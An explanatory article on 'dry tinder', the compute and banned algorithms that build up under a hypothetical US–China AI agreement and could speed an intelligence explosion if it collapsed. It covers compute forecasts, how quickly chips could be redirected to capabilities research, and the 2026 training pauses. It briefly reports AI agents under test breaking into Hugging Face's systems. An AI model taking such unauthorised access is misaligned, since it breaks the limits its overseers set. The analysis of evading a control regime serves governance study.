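# Dry tinder: how compute built up under an AI agreement could speed an intelligence explosion if the agreement fails

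## What "dry tinder" means and where the worry comes from

In debates about AI governance, "dry tinder" is computing power that builds up while an agreement holds AI progress back, and that would speed up that progress if the agreement failed. Suppose the United States and China agree to stop improving AI algorithms in 2030, but their factories keep making chips. By 2033, the world has about a hundred times as much computing power for AI as in 2030. If the deal then collapsed, developers would resume work with the old algorithms and all the new hardware, and the progress that both governments wanted to slow down could happen much faster than if they had never signed a deal.

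Forethought researcher Tom Davidson popularized the term "dry tinder" in July 2026 with *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*. He compares the situation to a city that stops a fire at its gates and then builds huge structures out of dry tinder to study and guide the fire. He calls the analogy flawed because in the real case the fire must eventually pass through the city, a safe passage would make everyone rich, and a small group that let the fire in and controlled it could become hugely powerful.

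### The basic terms

Compute is the processing power of AI chips. Developers use it to train models, run them for customers and do experiments. Since chips differ in strength, forecasters often count compute in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the processing performance of one Nvidia H100, a widely used data-centre chip. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* projected a world stock of 100 million H100-equivalents for December 2027, ten times the stock of March 2025. Growth this large is easier to state in orders of magnitude, or OOMs. One OOM is a factor of ten, two are a factor of a hundred, and 0.7 is a factor of about five.

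Dry tinder would speed up a software-driven intelligence explosion. Much AI research consists of thinking up better algorithms, coding them and testing them in experiments. Once AI systems can do that work, a company can assign many copies to it. Their discoveries make the next system more capable or let the same chips run more copies, and the improved systems then do the next round of research. This loop needs no new chips, but the amount of compute still affects its pace because every copy runs on chips and every experiment uses some. That is why a hundredfold larger stock of compute matters so much to Davidson, who estimates that an explosion after the agreement collapsed in 2033 would run about 25 times faster.

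Nobody has yet seen such a loop run its course, and the worry makes sense only to people who think it could. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who heads the AI Futures Project, puts his median date for the full automation of AI research at the end of 2028, according to an 80,000 Hours Podcast interview (Rodriguez and Cox, 2026). In a comment reproduced in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* (Zvi, 2026), the journalist Timothy B. Lee found Kokotajlo's latest scenario so implausible that he did not know where to start. Someone who shares Lee's view has little reason to fear dry tinder or to want the agreement that would produce it.

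### Plan A in outline

That scenario, the target of Davidson's criticism, is the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, subtitled "Plan A". In it, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race to superintelligence, meaning AI that is smarter than humans in every way, and superintelligence arrives in 2040. Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026) write in *AI 2040*, their announcement of the scenario, that it would have come in 2030 without the deal. They recommend Plan A but don't predict it, and they put the odds of it or something like it happening at 5–20%.

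In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of the scenario without signing as a co-author, explains how the agreement would control chips. The two governments take joint control of the supply of new chips, which is feasible because few companies can design them and few factories can make them. They also trace the chips already in use. Most of these are in data centres that are hard to hide because they use as much electricity as power plants produce, and sales records lead to many of the rest. The AI Futures Project estimates that this search would find 98.5% of existing chips. Old and new chips then go into licensed data centres, where each side's inspectors can see what the other is doing.

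AI keeps improving inside those data centres, under a capability limit that both governments raise at the same rate. In the mid-2030s the governments stop at systems as capable as the best human experts. These systems then work on alignment, the problem of getting AI to pursue the goals people intend for it, until the authors think it is safe to go further.

Software progress slows in Plan A but does not quite stop. Companies can look for new algorithms as long as they publish what they find, and a body called the Consortium decides which algorithms are too dangerous to use. Most of the permitted gain in capability comes from larger training runs, which need more compute. Davidson's phrase about a pause in software from about 2030 is shorthand for this arrangement.

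Davidson accepts the safety argument for preferring hardware. With plenty of compute, developers can run very large models that reason in text people can read, whereas with less they would have to get the same ability from smaller models that use "neuralese", internal reasoning in a form people cannot read. The scenario's economy also depends on compute. By Alexander's account, AI takes most white-collar jobs, and the government pays Americans a "citizen's dividend" whose value it ties to compute. A government that wanted to avoid the build-up would therefore have to give up some of these benefits.

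Kokotajlo sees the danger too. He names four principles to Rodriguez and Cox: buy time, make AI research transparent, spread AI broadly and make progress reversible. He explains the last by the problem Davidson describes, which is that if the parties start racing again after some years, they will have one or even two orders of magnitude more compute than they would otherwise have had. He proposes that the data centres built after the deal should be destroyed if it breaks down, an arrangement known as mutually assured compute destruction. Davidson, who had raised the point when he commented on a draft, is otherwise sympathetic to Plan A but doubts that this solution would work.

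*AI 2040* also sketches other courses the United States could take. The most relevant to dry tinder is Plan S, a shutdown of AI development. According to Zvi's summary, the authors sympathise with Plan S but think it would be unstable and that few would agree to it.

### What counts as dry tinder

Most of the "dry tinder" in Davidson's argument is compute that is already in use. Under Plan A, the data centres run millions and eventually billions of AI workers, which do office jobs, look for cures and study alignment. An owner who broke the deal could switch the same chips from that work to running AI researchers and their experiments.

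Something like this reserve already exists. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* points out that much of the world's AI compute is outside the top labs, where its uses include visual generation, biology, robotics and recommender systems. A chip that recommends videos doesn't contribute to a race for superintelligence, but its owner could reassign it to work that does.

The plan does include idle chips, which it calls "cold storage". Each country sets this compute aside to fall back on after a breakdown, and the destruction scheme does not threaten it. A footnote to the Forethought post puts these reserves at the countries' pre-deal levels. If that refers to the amounts and not just each country's share, cold storage would be only about one hundredth of the world's compute by 2033, because the total would have grown a hundredfold by then.

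Davidson extends the worry to the means of making more chips. If China destroyed American data centres after a violation but left the chip factories, or fabs, standing, the United States could rebuild its compute quickly. If China also destroyed the fabs but spared the robots, the robots could build new fabs, which would make chips for new data centres. Fabs and robots determine how long a country stays without compute after losing it, though they would not make a race faster on the day the deal failed.

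The reserve also includes algorithms that the Consortium has banned. Because companies must publish their research, everyone knows the techniques judged too dangerous to use, and the stock of them grows each year. A defector could put the whole backlog into use almost at once and get more capability out of the chips it already had. This part of the reserve is often called an algorithmic overhang. Governments can't destroy it as they could the hardware, because the ideas are already published. Davidson worries about living with "algorithmic dry tinder" forever, though he acknowledges that trustworthy AI systems might one day enforce the ban indefinitely.

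He cares about how many owners the compute has as well as how much of it there is. During the 2030s, more and more companies and countries have enough compute and software to start a dangerously fast intelligence explosion of their own.

### The older idea of an overhang

Davidson's metaphor is new, but the idea is at least a decade older and is usually called "compute overhang" or "hardware overhang". An overhang exists when more compute is available than current AI development uses, so that progress can jump once some limit disappears. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) illustrates the mechanism with the World Wide Web, which went from an obscure technical standard to a household name very quickly because offices and homes already had computers, many with modems.

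In early versions of the idea, a lack of knowledge held back AI. Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, in *Intelligence Explosion* (2012), imagined that chips would keep getting cheaper while the algorithms for general intelligence remained out of reach. Whoever found the algorithms could then run enormous numbers of AI systems from the first day.

In 2023 the overhang became an argument against pausing. In an open letter that March, the Future of Life Institute asked AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Opponents replied that chips would keep improving and accumulating during the pause, and that the first large training run afterwards would catch up all at once, leaving society less time to adjust than steady progress would. OpenAI had made a similar argument a month earlier in *Planning for AGI and Beyond*, suggesting that takeoff would probably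 be slower if human-level AI arrived sooner, because the overhang would be smaller.

This objection is weaker against a plain pause. Companies buy chips in order to use them, and a long ban on large training runs would remove one of the main reasons to buy, so the overhang might turn out much smaller than past chip sales suggest. Under Plan A, however, the agreement itself encourages the build-up by directing progress towards hardware and making compute the basis of a booming economy. It also stops software progress at the point where Plan A assumes the intelligence explosion is about to begin. A government or company with enough chips would then mainly need to decide to go ahead, whereas Muehlhauser and Salamon's overhang required a discovery first.

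One commenter under the LessWrong copy of *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* doubts that an intelligence explosion is so near, arguing that current language models acquire deep new skills only through slow retraining and so cannot speed up research in the way the scenario supposes. The same commenter still thinks the tinder is real, because spending on language models is driving a massive build-up of compute with no agreement in force, and any better method that somebody finds could run on it. This is close to the 2012 version of the worry.

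In Davidson's sense, a fully booked data centre is as much tinder as an empty one. AI companies are now short of compute, and the title of the Second Thoughts essay has the overhang giving way to a "crunch". But a shortage means that customers want more chips than they can get, and it doesn't make the existing chips any harder to redirect.

### Whether any such agreement exists

As of late November 2026, the United States and China have no binding agreement of the kind Plan A describes. The nearest thing is the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in September to hold, which was to meet by November, as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. In a speech on 10 November, covered in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), the US Treasury Secretary,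 Scott Bessent, said he expected the two sides to use the dialogue to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release. He also said they had agreed on a direct channel for alerting each other to serious incidents.

The two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that they also agreed on guardrails for AI safety, but it does not specify them, and the claim needs better confirmation. At the Asia-Pacific summit in the same city, Trump told the other leaders that the United States opposed global rules that would constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump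 Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). US AI companies signed an accord with the White House in September, but it is voluntary and does not include China.

The two governments are still adversaries on chips, which Plan A would put under joint control. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers, and China's foreign and commerce ministries objected, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026).

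## How large the reserve of compute could become

The research group Epoch AI calculated in *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) that by the end of 2025, chipmakers had sold AI chips with the combined processing power of about 20 million H100s. Some of those chips were not yet installed, so Epoch AI's main estimate of what was running is the sales total from one quarter earlier, about 16 million. A two-quarter delay between sale and operation would lower the estimate to about 12 million.

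The stock tripled during 2025. *Globalni kapacitet AI-ja udvostručuje se svakih sedam mjeseci*, a report in the Croatian magazine Bug, puts growth since 2022 at a similar rate, about 3.3 times a year. Epoch AI expects similar growth in 2026, based on the big technology companies' spending plans. That would take the stock to about 60 million. AI 2027's forecast of 100 million for December 2027 may therefore be too low, since growth of only 2.2 times a year from the end of 2025 would be enough to reach it.

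Press figures for the number of AI chips can mislead. Epoch AI counted 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and doubling every nine months would bring that to 320 million by the end of 2028. *The impending, inescapable deluge of artificial intelligence*, by Satariano, Mozur and colleagues, cites Epoch AI for 20 million chips "today", a doubling roughly every nine months and about 200 million chips by the end of 2028.

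### Who uses the compute today

In September, Epoch AI published more detailed estimates for the five largest frontier developers in *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). The figures are in millions of H100-equivalents and include compute used for both research and serving customers.

| Developer | End of 2024 | End of 2025 | 90% range for 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 0.38 | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 |
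| Google DeepMind | 0.42 | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 |
| Anthropic | 0.21 | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.20 | 0.64 | 0.59–0.79 |

Together they had about 6.1 million, or 38% of the 16 million that were probably running. If installation took two quarters, their share would be closer to half, although a longer delay would also lower the estimates for Google and Meta.

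The estimate for OpenAI is among the firmest. OpenAI disclosed that its data centres had 1.9 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimated how many chips this capacity could power, based on which Nvidia chips the company had probably added each year and how much power each type draws once installed. As a check, it divided OpenAI's reported cloud bill of $16.3 billion by rental prices and got almost the same number, 1.64 million chips.

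Google's and Meta's use is harder to estimate because each company divides a large fleet of chips between its AI lab and the rest of its business. Epoch AI puts DeepMind's share of Google's running chips at 46%, with a range of 32% to 67%, and describes its split for Meta as rough. Still, with 16 million chips running, the five developers would use most of the world's compute only if nearly all of them were at the top of their ranges.

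That leaves about 10 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI does not fully break down how they are used. Some run recommender systems and other specialised workloads, and others are probably used by smaller language-model companies and firms that run open-weight models. This compute is the first candidate for a reserve because it is already built and connected to power, and an agreement aimed at frontier research would allow most of its current uses to continue. Some of it belongs to companies with their own frontier labs, such as Meta, which could expand its lab without buying more compute, though it would lose some advertising income.

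However, the pool of compute outside the labs may not last. The five developers' compute grew about fourfold in 2025, while the world's grew threefold. In an illustration by Epoch AI, if OpenAI and Anthropic together had 20% of the world's compute and these growth rates continued, they would have about 80% within five years. By 2030, the reserve might therefore consist mainly of chips that frontier companies use to serve their own customers. The AI Futures Project's *Plan A* would spread these chips more widely, because it has dozens of companies around the world catch up to the frontier.

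### The projection for Plan A

Davidson takes the figures behind his hundredfold increase from the scenario's compute supplement, which he quotes in a footnote to the Forethought post. In Plan A, the world's stock of compute grows by roughly 0.7 orders of magnitude a year from 2030 to 2033 and by 0.1 to 0.3 orders of magnitude a year from 2034 to 2040.

At 0.7 orders of magnitude (OOMs) a year, or fivefold annual growth, the stock of compute would grow by 2.1 OOMs in three years, a factor of 126 by the start of 2033. Davidson rounds this to 100. He then adds one more year at 0.7 OOMs and six years at 0.2, the middle of the later range, for another 1.9 OOMs, which he also rounds to a factor of 100. Over the ten years, the stock would grow by 4 OOMs, to 10,000 times its 2030 size.

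The growth rate after 2033 is much less certain than the earlier rate. At 0.1 OOMs a year the total is about 2,500, and at 0.3 it is about 40,000. Davidson counts 2033 as a year of fast growth. If the slowdown instead began at the start of that year, the middle estimate would fall to about 3,200.

In every version, most of the build-up happens early. The first four years supply 2.8 of the 4 orders of magnitude, and from 2034 the stock grows by a factor of 1.26 to 2 a year, which is slower than today. The crucial assumption is therefore that the world can multiply its compute by five every year for four years at the start of the 2030s.

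Hundredfold growth in three years is faster than the scenario's rules seem to permit. The countries in the agreement cap growth in compute and robot production at 4x a year, and three years of fourfold growth give a factor of only 64. The most likely explanation is that the cap doesn't take effect until around 2032, since two years of fivefold growth and one of fourfold growth give exactly 100. It is also unclear whether "4x annual growth" means that production each year reaches four times its previous level or increases by four times that level, which would make it five times as large.

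The scenario also caps the United States at 5 billion H100-equivalents in 2032. If the world's stock grows by a factor of 2.2 each year from the end of 2025 to the end of 2029, it will be about 470 million when the fast growth begins and about 12 billion by the end of 2031. Five billion would be a little over 40% of that, a plausible share for a country that goes from about 80% before the deal to 35% in 2040. By the end of 2032, however, the world would have about 47 billion, and the US share would be only about a tenth. The cap therefore fits the hundredfold projection if it applies to the start of 2032, but if it applies to the end, one of the two figures is off by several times.

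At $40,000 each, the price of an H100 given in Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, five billion H100-equivalents would cost $200 trillion, roughly twice the world's current annual output. But processing power per dollar has risen by about 49% a year since 2023, according to an Epoch AI figure cited in Heffernan's *The 2030 Compute Landscape*. Six more years at that rate would cut the cost to about $18 trillion, still more than half of current annual US output. This becomes affordable in the scenario because AI workers and robots transform the economy, with US output growing by more than 80% a year from 2033.

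### What could slow the build-up

Forecasts that leave out such a transformation are much lower. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a project on Europe's place in AI, projects that growth in compute will slow from a historical rate of 3.4 times a year to about 2.2 times now and 1.25 times by 2031. It attributes the slowdown to supply chain bottlenecks, mainly in extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, the technique that prints the finest features on advanced chips. A single Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines. In the interview *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*, Dylan Patel, founder of the chip-research firm SemiAnalysis, also expects ASML to be the main constraint by 2030 and predicts a severe shortage of memory chips.

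The figure of 1.25 should be treated with some caution, because it measures growth in electrical power and comes from a curve that flattens by design. An earlier version of the Europe 2031 forecast starts from the AI Futures Project's estimate of 300 gigawatts of AI compute in 2030 and extends it by a year with a logistic curve, reaching 373 gigawatts in 2031. Chips also do more work per watt each year. Heffernan estimates that improvement at about 1.34 times a year, and if the whole stock improved at this rate, processing power would grow by nearly 1.7 times a year.

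The table compares these rates over the ten years that Davidson considers. Each number is a multiple of the stock at the start of 2030.

| Growth of the stock | Start of 2033 | Start of 2040 |
|---|---|---|
| Plan A: 5x a year to the end of 2033, then 1.6x | about 126 | about 10,000 |
| 4x a year to the end of 2033, then 1.6x | 64 | about 4,000 |
| 2x a year | 8 | about 1,000 |
| 1.25x a year in power, with 1.34x more work per watt | about 5 | about 170 |
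| 1.25x a year | about 2 | about 9 |

The reserve in 2040 would be a tenth of the size Davidson fears if compute doubles every year, and about a thousandth if it grows 1.25x a year. The gap is already wide by 2033, when doubling would have multiplied compute by 8 rather than 126.

Another of Epoch AI's arguments suggests that compute would roughly double each year. Companies order data centres in stages and look at the returns before ordering more, and the wait between stages grows because larger projects take longer. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that each tenfold increase in scale adds about a year. OpenAI had over $15 billion worth of compute when Epoch AI wrote this, and growth of 2.2 times a year would have led to a trillion-dollar cluster in about 2030. With the longer waits, Epoch AI expects it around 2035. Spending would then grow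 about 1.5 times a year, and compute would double annually if each dollar also bought 30% more processing power every year. This estimate covers one company's investment, and the world's stock could grow faster if many companies built at the same time.

Electricity is the most disputed limit. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) projects that, if past trends continue, the leading AI supercomputer of June 2030 will need 2 million chips, $200 billion and 9 gigawatts. The chips and the money look attainable, but 9 gigawatts is the output of nine nuclear reactors and more than any existing industrial site uses. Patel, however, thinks the United States will have no problem scaling its power supply. The two views are compatible, because companies can spread a training run over several sites. A reserve has even less need for a single huge site, since its chips can work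 separately until someone breaks the agreement.

About half of the data centres due to open in the United States face delay or cancellation, according to press reports cited by Tangermann in *OpenAI's Latest Thing It's Bragging About Is Actually Kind of Sad*, and electrical components are in short supply. But Westenberg reports in *Is Compute the New Oil?* that Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta spent $208.7 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier.

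Money could also relieve the shortage of chip factories. Nvidia's 2025 earnings would have covered three years of capital spending by TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes its chips, according to the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Thoughts on the AI buildout*. But the industry as a whole cannot increase its spending indefinitely. AI investment is approaching $1 trillion a year, almost 1% of world output. Epoch AI calculates that fourfold annual growth in compute would soon require investment to more than double every year, which it considers feasible only if AI starts to accelerate economic growth dramatically.

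Plan A assumes that by 2030 AI is good enough to do much of the work of designing chips and running factories, and that robots build more factories. Someone who doubts this has reason to prefer the lower rows of the table, but also to find Plan A less attractive, because the economic boom is one of the main arguments for it.

### Whether an agreement would shrink the stock

All of these forecasts depend on continued demand for chips, and a ban on large training runs would remove one of the main reasons to buy them. Satariano and colleagues report that many technology leaders believe the companies with the most compute will build the most advanced systems and take the largest share of the profit. Some economists already worry that companies are spending faster than they can profit. Such a ban might end the AI boom in a crash, as happened with the railway and dot-com booms.

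There are good reasons to expect a smaller effect. OpenAI devoted about half of its compute spending to research and development in 2025. If all five large developers did the same, research used about 3 million H100-equivalents, less than a fifth of the world's running compute. A ban on frontier research would leave the other uses in place. Demand for existing models is also very strong: Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, and Epoch AI reports that the price of renting chips has gone up by about 30% this year. SemiAnalysis's staff likewise argue that demand for compute is still outrunning supply, as Kantrowitz reports in *Can AI Keep Growing Exponentially?*

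It is hard to say how long that would last with frozen models. Customers might keep finding new uses for the models for years, or they might be buying all they want within a few years. Until then, customers would pay to use the chips freed from research. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose a milder measure along these lines for the time before a treaty. In their invented example, a company cuts the share of its compute that goes to capabilities research from 64% to 19% and raises the share that serves customers from 19% to 51%. The chips stay where they are and more of them earn money, so the company has less reason to stop buying chips.

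Orders placed before an agreement would keep adding chips after it. Contracts for cloud compute typically run for five years. At the end of 2025, Meta had non-cancelable commitments of $30 billion for 2026 and about $20 billion a year for 2029 and 2030, although these include things other than compute. A government could release companies from such contracts, but it would have to decide to stop the build-up of compute as well as the research.

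The stock of compute would keep growing even if spending stopped growing. Suppose the stock has just tripled in a year, as the world's did in 2025, and buyers keep spending the same amount as in that year for another decade. If each dollar buys 30% more processing power every year, the stock ends up almost 40 times as large. Even if owners scrapped every chip after six years, it would be more than 30 times as large. An agreement that only ended the growth in spending would therefore still leave a large reserve, though a much smaller one than Plan A would.

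Under Plan A, companies want so many chips and robots that permits to make them become scarce and expensive. Governments could limit the stock by issuing fewer permits, but that would block investment that companies are eager to make. Under Plan S, where nearly all AI development stops, the size of the stock would depend largely on whether people could keep using existing AI systems. A real decline would probably require a ban on use or a cap on production, along with enough time for existing chips to wear out.

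### How fast chips age

AI chips are commonly written off over six years, and Epoch AI uses that period in estimating the yearly cost of SpaceXAI's Colossus data centres. A chip still works after that, but it loses value relative to newer chips. Nvidia's GB200 does the work of about 2.5 H100s on about 1.4 times the power of one, so an owner who is short of electricity has good reason to replace the older chip.

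H100 rental prices fell at first, as expected. A one-year rental cost about $3 an hour in 2023 and a little over $2 during 2024, and by August 2025 customers who signed for three years paid about $1.30. Longer contracts are cheaper, so the $1.30 figure exaggerates the fall. Then the shortage of compute pushed prices back up. Amazon raised the price of its reserved H100s from $5.19 to $5.97 an hour between August and October 2026, according to Westenberg, and Patel argues that an H100 is worth more today than it was three years ago. Owners keep old chips running when compute is scarce.

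Ageing would barely reduce the reserve under Plan A. Even if every chip that existed at the start of 2034 were useless by 2040, the stock would lose only about 6%, because later chips would far outnumber the old ones.

Chip failures would matter much more if production stopped, though not for some years. If the stock of compute has been tripling every year, two thirds of its capacity is less than a year old and almost nine tenths is less than two years old. If factories then made no more chips and each chip lasted exactly six years, nearly 90% of the capacity would remain after four years and two thirds after five, and the rest would disappear during the sixth. Real chips would fail more gradually, and owners who couldn't replace them would take better care of them. A government that stopped production but broke the deal within four years would still have most of the compute it started with.

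## How quickly compute could be moved to capabilities research

A government or company that broke the agreement would have plenty of chips, but most of them would be busy with other work. Before the chips could help improve AI, someone would have to gain control of them, drop the current users, supply power and cooling, connect the chips where the work requires it, install suitable software and load AI models good enough to do research. Many of these steps can happen at the same time, so the slowest one determines how long the move takes.

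The delays in this table are rough estimates for an owner who prepared nothing in advance.

| Step | Chips already serving customers | Chips in a warehouse |
|---|---|---|
| Gain control | Hours within one company, weeks if a government takes over other companies' chips | The same |
| Drop current users | Hours | No delay |
| Supply power and cooling | Usually no delay | Months, or years if the site needs a new power plant |
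| Start AI researchers | Hours to days | The same, after installation |
| Start small experiments | Days | The same, after installation |
| Start a large training run | Weeks to months | The same, after installation |

### Control of the chips and their current users

Cloud companies own virtually all the compute that OpenAI and Anthropic use, according to Epoch AI, but the developers choose what to run on it. Their managers can move compute between projects without asking anyone outside the company. The American Bazaar reports that OpenAI moved computing power and staff from experimental projects to ChatGPT, and that a vice president of research left after managers repeatedly turned down his requests for more resources. A company that used its dry tinder would instead move compute from products to capabilities research.

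A government that wanted most of its country's compute would need chips from many companies. Berg and Ho (2025), in *How big could an "AI Manhattan Project" get?*, estimate that pooling American compute would give the largest project four to five times as much as it would otherwise have. They don't estimate how long the legal transfer would take. They suggest using the Defense Production Act to supply the project with electricity. The act lets the US government put its own orders first and requisition resources, and the government invoked it more than 100 times during the COVID pandemic. If the government could take over chips in a similar way, the transfer seems more likely to take weeks than months, with disputes about compensation left for later.

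Stopping the existing work is quick. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how OpenAI responded by immediately halting frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could run code or use tools with internet access. Dropping customers would be just as easy technically, but the compute's owner would lose their payments and, under Plan A, offices and laboratories would lose AI workers they depend on.

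However, a defector could move a lot of compute to capabilities research and still keep most of its customers. If a country's compute has grown a hundredfold, a tenth of it is ten times what the country had at the start.

### AI researchers, training runs and experiments

Running AI researchers is the easiest kind of capabilities research to start. Running a finished model, called inference, works the same way whether the model answers a customer or plans an experiment. The operator loads the model and sends it research tasks. Groups of chips handle these tasks separately, so they don't need fast links to other sites, but the AI researchers do need ordinary computers to write and test code.

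The location of the chips also matters little, because an automated researcher would run equally well at a site built for inference or one built for training. McKinsey's *The future AI workload* describes inference sites in and near cities, where they can respond quickly to users, and large, densely packed campuses for training. It projects that inference will take more than half of all AI compute by 2030.

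Large training runs are harder to start because many chips have to work together on one model. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) describes a common method in which several copies of the model each learn from part of the data, update their own parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and then synchronise. If the links between chips are slow, expensive chips spend most of their time waiting. *The Rise of Sparse Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) gives speeds of over 400 gigabits a second for links inside training clusters and under 10 for those available to decentralised training.

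*Mixtures of Subspaces for Bandwidth Efficient Context Parallel Training* (2026) shows how much slow links between chips can delay training. The researchers used eight chips to train a small model of 800 million parameters, first with links of 100 gigabits a second and then with internet-grade links of 300 megabits a second. Training was more than 20 times slower over the internet-grade links, and the researchers estimated that a full run would take over 150 days. But when they compressed the data that the chips exchanged, the slow links did almost as well as the fast ones.

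Large developers already train across several sites. OpenAI did so for GPT-4.5 and Google for Gemini 1.5, although neither has published how far apart the sites were. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* suggests that companies could connect more distant sites through "dark fibre", the large amount of unused optical cable already in the ground in the United States. Someone would still have to install equipment at each end.

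Better training methods could reduce the need for such links. In the simulations in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), a method of training across data centres needed orders of magnitude less bandwidth than the ordinary one. New chips could usually join without interrupting the run, and the paper suggests using the method to gather spare compute from different regions. This could help a defector whose chips are spread across many sites that serve customers, though simulations can't establish that it would work with millions of chips.

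Even with good links, developers need to prepare for a very large run by first doing smaller ones to find problems that appear only as a model grows. Berg and Ho think this may partly explain why GPT-4.5 took longer and needed more human effort than expected. Extra chips can shorten each trial run, but developers still have to wait for one result before they choose the next step. A delay of weeks to months therefore seems likely for a run much larger than any before it.

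A standard server contains eight H100s, which is enough to train a small model, so a data centre built to serve customers could run thousands of small experiments side by side. Its operators would first have to install training software and copy over the data, which would probably take days.

Some large-scale training can also use scattered chips. In reinforcement learning (RL), a model attempts many tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that succeeds. The attempts are inference, so scattered chips can run them. A separate group of chips updates the model and sends the new version to the scattered chips.

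*AuroraRL* (2026) tested this arrangement with two training chips in the United States and four inference chips, first all in Canada and then spread across Canada, Japan, the Netherlands and Iceland. Spreading out the inference chips slowed a system that sent the whole model after every update by 83%, but slowed AuroraRL, which sends only the parameters that have changed, by 13.7%. The model had only four billion parameters, but the result suggests that inference sites could do much of the work in RL without new cables.

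### Chips built for one job

Counting compute in H100-equivalents can hide differences between chips. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* treats this measure as most directly relevant to training and a good proxy for inference, which is reasonable for general-purpose chips because they can do both.

An inference-only chip would be harder to redirect to training. Training requires keeping intermediate results in memory, working backwards through them to calculate corrections, and sharing those corrections with other chips. A chip designed to run finished models cheaply can leave out some of the memory, numerical precision or fast links that this requires, and new software can't restore them. But the chip could still run AIs that do capabilities research, so it would still be dry tinder.

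Chips with one model's weights built in are more restrictive. The weights are most of a model's parameters, and an ordinary chip can load a different set within minutes. According to The Next Platform, the company Taalas etches AI models onto transistors, so changing the model would mean making new chips. If the built-in model were good enough, such a chip could be used for research, but it couldn't run the better models that the research produced, so it would soon fall behind in an intelligence explosion.

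It is unclear how common specialised chips will become. Many people expect AI to need cheaper inference-only chips, perhaps outside the big data centres, but Deloitte is sceptical.

### Chips in storage

A chip that already serves customers has a building, cooling and a power connection. But operators often install more hardware than a site can run at full power, as *PowerScale* (2026) explains. If a defector tried to run every chip at full power, some would have to slow down or stop. The defector would lose some compute but wouldn't have to wait for a new power supply.

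Stored chips might have none of these things. Chips in Plan A's "cold storage" could start running within days if countries kept them installed in finished data centres, but chips in a warehouse would first need a data centre to house them. Berg and Ho note that xAI built its Colossus cluster in just over four months, and that 16 months would normally be very impressive for a similar project.

Electricity could take longer. Power plants of more than 3 gigawatts have historically taken about five years to build, although Berg and Ho expect government backing to shorten this considerably. In 2025 Anthropic complained that slow and inconsistent regulation was delaying American data centres, power plants and transmission lines by years. Berg and Ho calculate that 27 million H100-equivalents would need 7.4 gigawatts. At that rate, 100 million in storage would need about 27 gigawatts, almost four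 times the capacity of the world's largest nuclear plant.

Even Nvidia, which sells the chips, has begun to secure sites for them. Its *Securing the Infrastructure of Intelligence* announces a deal for capacity at a technology campus in Ohio, where OpenAI will be the tenant. Stored chips would add little compute in the first weeks after the agreement broke down unless they already had sites like this.

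### Models and banned algorithms

This compute could start an intelligence explosion only with AI that can do the research. Under Plan A, developing that AI should cause little delay, because the permitted systems are close to this level from the start. If an agreement instead froze models at a much weaker level, a defector would first have to train better ones, with all the delays of a large training run, and might not know how.

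AI models can already make some discoveries. In July 2026 OpenAI reported that an internal model had come up with PowerCool while working on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public benchmark for training a small language model in as few steps as possible. PowerCool is a new schedule for lowering the learning rate, which sets how much each training step changes the parameters.

PowerCool also illustrates why algorithms may be the quickest part of the reserve to use. A developer who knows the formula could add it to a training program with a few lines of code. A defector could just as quickly adopt the techniques the Consortium has banned, without building data centres, buying chips or dropping customers.

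Gains on the first day are most plausible from techniques that get more out of an existing model, such as a better way to divide a research problem among many copies. A new learning-rate schedule would help only after someone trains a model with it, and a new kind of model, such as one that reasons in neuralese, might need a large training run of its own. Techniques that worked in small experiments could also fail in bigger models. The backlog of techniques might therefore bring some gains within hours and others only after months.

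Hardware design could also slow the move to capabilities research. To protect against theft, Davidson suggests designing legitimate hardware and software for each other, so that the best software would run very inefficiently on a covert project's chips. Chips fitted closely enough to the permitted algorithms might also run banned ones badly.

### The training pauses of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic paused some training in 2026. The pauses were voluntary safety decisions and much smaller than anything in Plan A, but OpenAI's in particular give some idea of how quickly work can restart.

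After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI paused RL training for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Smaller training runs, other research and work on customer products continued, according to Fortune (2026). Engineers soon restored a limited way for models to run code, then checked each type of work separately before letting it resume. On 18 August, about a month after the break-in, a significant number of jobs involving Astra, OpenAI's next model, were still waiting for more secure systems. The company restarted its large frontier RL run on 28 August, and OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) adds that some smaller experimental runs were still on hold on 1 September.

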